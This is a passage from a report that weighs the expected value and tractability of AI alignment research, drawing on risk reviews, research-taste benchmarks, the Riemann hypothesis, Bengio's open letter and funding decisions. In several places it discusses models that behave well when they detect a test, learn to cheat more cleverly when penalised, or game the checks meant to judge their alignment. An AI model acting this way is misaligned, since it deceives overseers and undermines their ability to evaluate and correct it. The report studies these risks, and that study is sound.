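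The expected-value calculation is much less useful for choosing between alignment research and other ways of preventing a takeover. If the alternative is lobbying for a treaty, the 8 billion lives appear on both sides and cancel. The result is also very sensitive to any chance that the research does harm. Suppose the 100 researcher-years carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a takeover, for example by persuading a company to trust a method that doesn't work. That is an expected loss of 80,000 lives. This loss is small compared with the high estimate, but if the chance of solving alignment in time is 1% and the other inputs are high, it turns an expected gain of 76,800 lives into an expected loss of 3,200. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the risk is one in 100,000 or one in a million.

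### Is there evidence that alignment is tractable?

The low risk ratings are weak evidence about whether alignment is tractable. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but they credited this mainly to the models' not yet being capable enough to do worse, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A weak model would be low-risk whether alignment was easy or impossible. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their own review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

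Anthropic argues that its tests have not missed severe misalignment, citing experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training exercises, the way it trained the new models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each line of evidence makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic argues that together they make it very unlikely. Combining the evidence this way works if the errors are independent. But several lines could fail together if a model could behave well whenever it detected a test, and Anthropic lists underestimating this ability among the limitations of its argument.

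OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so researchers use a limited set of tests as a proxy. OpenAI found that models that think about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite, and the result surprised even the people who built the tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better outside them, so the tests were informative. But a setting that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

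*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) makes a more general complaint. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control, and that good scores may only show that training taught the models to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. If so, researchers cannot yet measure their progress well enough to tell how much an extra year of work achieves, which a funder needs to know.

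Researchers who know the evidence well draw different conclusions from it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, says he has never been more confident that AI can stay under human control. Christiano calls the current fixes promising but partial. He thinks training tends to produce models that aim for high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. These views do not flatly contradict each other, because Bengio is confident about a design LawZero is still developing, while Christiano is worried about the methods companies use now.

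Some people think that no amount of work could succeed. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued from the theory of computation that nobody can write a procedure that decides, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. The argument is related to Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out any general method for deciding nontrivial questions about what programs do. The usual reply is that engineers don't have to judge every program. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, yet programmers routinely write programs they can prove will stop. Similarly, people might build one capable system they have good reason to trust, without being able to assess all the others.

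This seems a complete answer to the argument from Rice's theorem, but it doesn't show that alignment is solvable. Developers train today's models rather than writing them line by line, and then have to find out what they have made. Whether this process can produce a system that anyone has good reason to trust is an empirical question that no theorem settles. Answering the impossibility arguments therefore removes a reason to put the chance of success at zero, but it doesn't justify putting it at 50%.

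### The lesson from mathematics

People have recently been badly wrong about how hard some famous problems were. In November 2026, people using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. That month, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi had heard of a proof made with Anthropic's Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but had not yet examined it. Someone who had applied Cotton-Barratt's box to the problem ten years earlier would have counted more than 150 years of failure by excellent mathematicians and concluded that a proof was unlikely in the next decade.

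That conclusion would have been sensible for human mathematicians, but the supply of work has changed. A hundredfold increase in effort is fewer than seven doublings, which might take human researchers a century and a large group of AI agents a few weeks. In the report's first worked example, the problem had a 40% chance of being soluble after 100 researcher-years of work, and if soluble, it would take less than 10,000 in total. If AI systems could bring the total to 5,000, they would have about an 85% chance of finding a solution, assuming one existed. If they found nothing, the chance that the problem was soluble would fall to about 9%. AI research on this scale therefore settles the matter fairly quickly either way, as long as people can tell when the problem has been solved.

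Alignment lacks that last condition. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 solutions to a problem and 20 of them are right. A proof checker would pick out the 20. But suppose the only test available passes 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It would pass 19 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so an answer that passed would have only a 16% chance of being right. With ten times as many proposals, that chance would stay the same and ten times as many wrong answers would pass.

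Real cases could be worse, because AI systems trained to pass a test may get better at passing it without getting better at what it measures. Christiano's worry about cheating applies to any model working on its own alignment. A mathematician usually has time to withdraw a false proof, but a company that accepts a false solution to alignment may already have deployed a dangerous system.

The Riemann hypothesis is thus a good reason to be less sure that alignment is out of reach, particularly the parts that people can state precisely and check. It is much weaker evidence about the rest, because mathematicians knew what a proof of the hypothesis would have to show long before anyone had one, while alignment researchers do not agree on what a solution would have to show.

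### What is left for people to do?

AI already does some research tasks better than the people who specialise in them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. They gave each model eight open-ended problems in AI research, including training models to withstand hostile prompts. The model could only describe experiments. The same separate coding agent always ran them and reported the results, so programming skill could not affect the comparison much. At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each problem under the same conditions.

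The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), and it cost about 30 times as much. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up, so the recent gain has mostly been in reaching a good result sooner.

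Jaffe and Sherburn, not the model, chose the problems, and they chose ones with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Models do worse when they have to judge what is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, then used the scores to select 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferred. They estimated that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

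The proposals test scores models on their agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it was right and they were wrong. But nobody has a better standard yet. The gap between models and researchers may not last, but it would be unwise to let models choose which safety research to pursue while it exists.

Faster research also brings the deadline closer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, discusses METR's finding that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (margin of error 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought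 the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that people have put 10,000 researcher-years into alignment, that solving the problem would take at most a million, and that 1,000 researchers are working on it. They would have six years before the deadline at the old pace of progress, but at twice that pace they have three. If the problem can be solved at all, their chance of success depends on whether AI speeds up their work as much as everyone else's.

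| Pace | Researcher-years before the deadline | Chance of success if soluble |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6,000 | 10.2% |
| AI progress doubles, alignment research does not | 3,000 | 5.7% |
| AI also doubles the speed of half of each alignment project | 4,000 | 7.3% |
| AI also doubles the speed of all alignment research | 6,000 | 10.2% |

In the third case, even an infinitely fast AI could do no better than 6,000 researcher-years, because the half of the work that it can't speed up would still take as long as before. This suggests that human researchers are now most useful on that half. A researcher who spends two years on an experiment that a model could run next spring has probably brought the result forward by only a few months, whereas one who spends them on a reliable way to check what models claim about alignment is working on what limits overall progress. The expected value of human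 work has therefore moved towards choosing problems and checking answers, and someone who wants to know whether her own job is worth doing has to ask whether it involves that kind of work.

The timing of the deadline is uncertain. As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, and the median date for AI that far exceeds human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, but a researcher whose project needs four years should still take the earlier date seriously.

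### Leaving the technical work

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of two decades on the theory of alignment. In a January 2024 strategy update, it put policy first, public communication second and research third. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and it had grown more pessimistic that technical work would succeed soon enough unless policy gave the field more time.

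This is expected-value reasoning without the numbers, but some can be taken from the last table. On those figures, restoring the lost three years would raise the chance of success by about 4.5 percentage points, while 100 extra researcher-years at the faster pace would raise it by about 0.17. So 100 people who spent a year on policy instead would do more good if they made such an agreement about 4 percentage points more likely. That is a high bar for 100 people, but an agreement might also prevent a takeover directly, which would lower the bar, and MIRI thinks the odds of technical success are much lower than these figures assume. MIRI kept its hope through the change, since it still wanted the same outcome and thought it possible. It moved its effort to where it thought the chance was better.

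Christiano reached a similar diagnosis but made a different choice. His research centre works on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. Work like this is easy to overvalue because the backup is less likely to succeed in the cases where people need it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment is fairly easy, so that ordinary methods work and the backup would also work 30% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, ordinary methods fail and the backup works only 2% of the time. The chance that the backup is both needed and successful is therefore 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.8%. Multiplying its average chance of working, about 19%, by the 40% chance of needing it would wrongly give 7.5%. Even at 0.8%, the work may be a very good use of a small team when so few others are preparing for that case.

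### Is some alignment work harmful?

The method that Christiano helped invent trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It makes models much better at doing what users want, and it was a key part of what made ChatGPT possible. ChatGPT's success convinced Bengio that AI was far closer to dangerous abilities than he had assumed. So one of the field's main successes may have helped start the race that the field now fears. How much the method is to blame depends on how soon somebody else would have found it, which nobody knows. A funder who counted the method's benefits but not this possible harm would have overestimated its expected value.

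Bengio thinks safety staff at the leading AI companies face this problem now. In an open letter of October 2026, he urges those who put safety first to leave. He argues that their efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admits there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

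Whether a researcher should leave an AI company for LawZero can depend heavily on who would replace her. Suppose her work at the company lowers the chance of a takeover by three in a million but raises it by one in a million by helping the company move faster. At LawZero she would lower it by two in a million and do no such harm. If nobody would replace her at the company, the two jobs are equally good. If the company would hire someone who does 90% as much good and exactly as much harm, her presence there lowers the chance by only 0.3 in a million, and she should clearly leave. But her reason for leaving would be that her work there is easily replaced, since the harm would continue without her. Bengio's point about harm is strongest for people whom the company can't replace, who also have the best reasons to stay.

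But only part of his letter is about consequences. He asks his readers to reflect on whether they want to be *part* of an effort that may push humanity towards the brink, and he describes his own failure to face what his work might do. This is an appeal to duty and complicity, which would apply even to someone whose departure changed nothing. He also writes that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken literally, this can't guide a choice, since staying, leaving and halting all carry some risk. It makes better sense as a demand on the companies, which are imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it.

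Bengio says he is confident about LawZero, which is a stronger statement than hope. Confidence is a claim about probability, so other people can question it. Critics reply that the companies are moving so fast, and spending so much, that LawZero's design may arrive too late to matter. In an interview a month later, published by CBS News as *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he put the matter more neutrally. He told AI researchers to look honestly at the consequences of their work and at the best use of their time given their values. That is close to asking about opportunity cost, except that what counts as best depends on each researcher's values.

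The letter also quotes Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and described an atmosphere of near-resignation among former colleagues. They had accepted that the race would happen and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, though they thought there was a decent chance that everything would spiral out of control. Their attitude is much like Carol's, and expected value can defend it if one person's departure would change nothing. But the same reasoning leads everyone to stay, including people who might have slowed the race by leaving together.

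Joe Benton, one of the three people behind the proposals test, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, and that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI smarter than any person. Benton chose to evaluate companies from outside, at METR, and gave as the main reason that the work would do the most good there. Outside evaluation is also one way to produce the evidence about tractability that, as Cotra describes, everyone lacks.

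### Why funders pay for it

Funding for technical work has continued to grow. Bengio reports that the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero in October 2026. If a researcher-year costs $300,000, that would fund nearly 700 of them. This would save about 26 million lives in expectation on the high estimate above, and about 2,100 on the low one. Spending the money on malaria nets would have saved roughly 44,000. A government that can't choose between the two estimates can't claim that the expected-value calculation requires the grant. It can reasonably say that the state has a duty to protect its citizens from a danger that private companies are creating, and that buying nets is not a substitute for that protection.

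Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. The minister responsible justified the fund by its aim of making sure that AI behaves in people's interests, and did not estimate the chance that the research would work.

Coefficient Giving, whose comparison of two grants introduced expected value at the start of this report, comes closest to the redundancy argument. Early in 2025, under its old name, it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. A funder that accepts a high rate of failure in return for a few large successes has reason to spread its money this way, since it can't tell in advance which area will matter. Funding many areas is also a reasonable response to not knowing how hard the problem is. It protects the funder against backing the wrong approach, but all 21 areas could still fail for the same reason.
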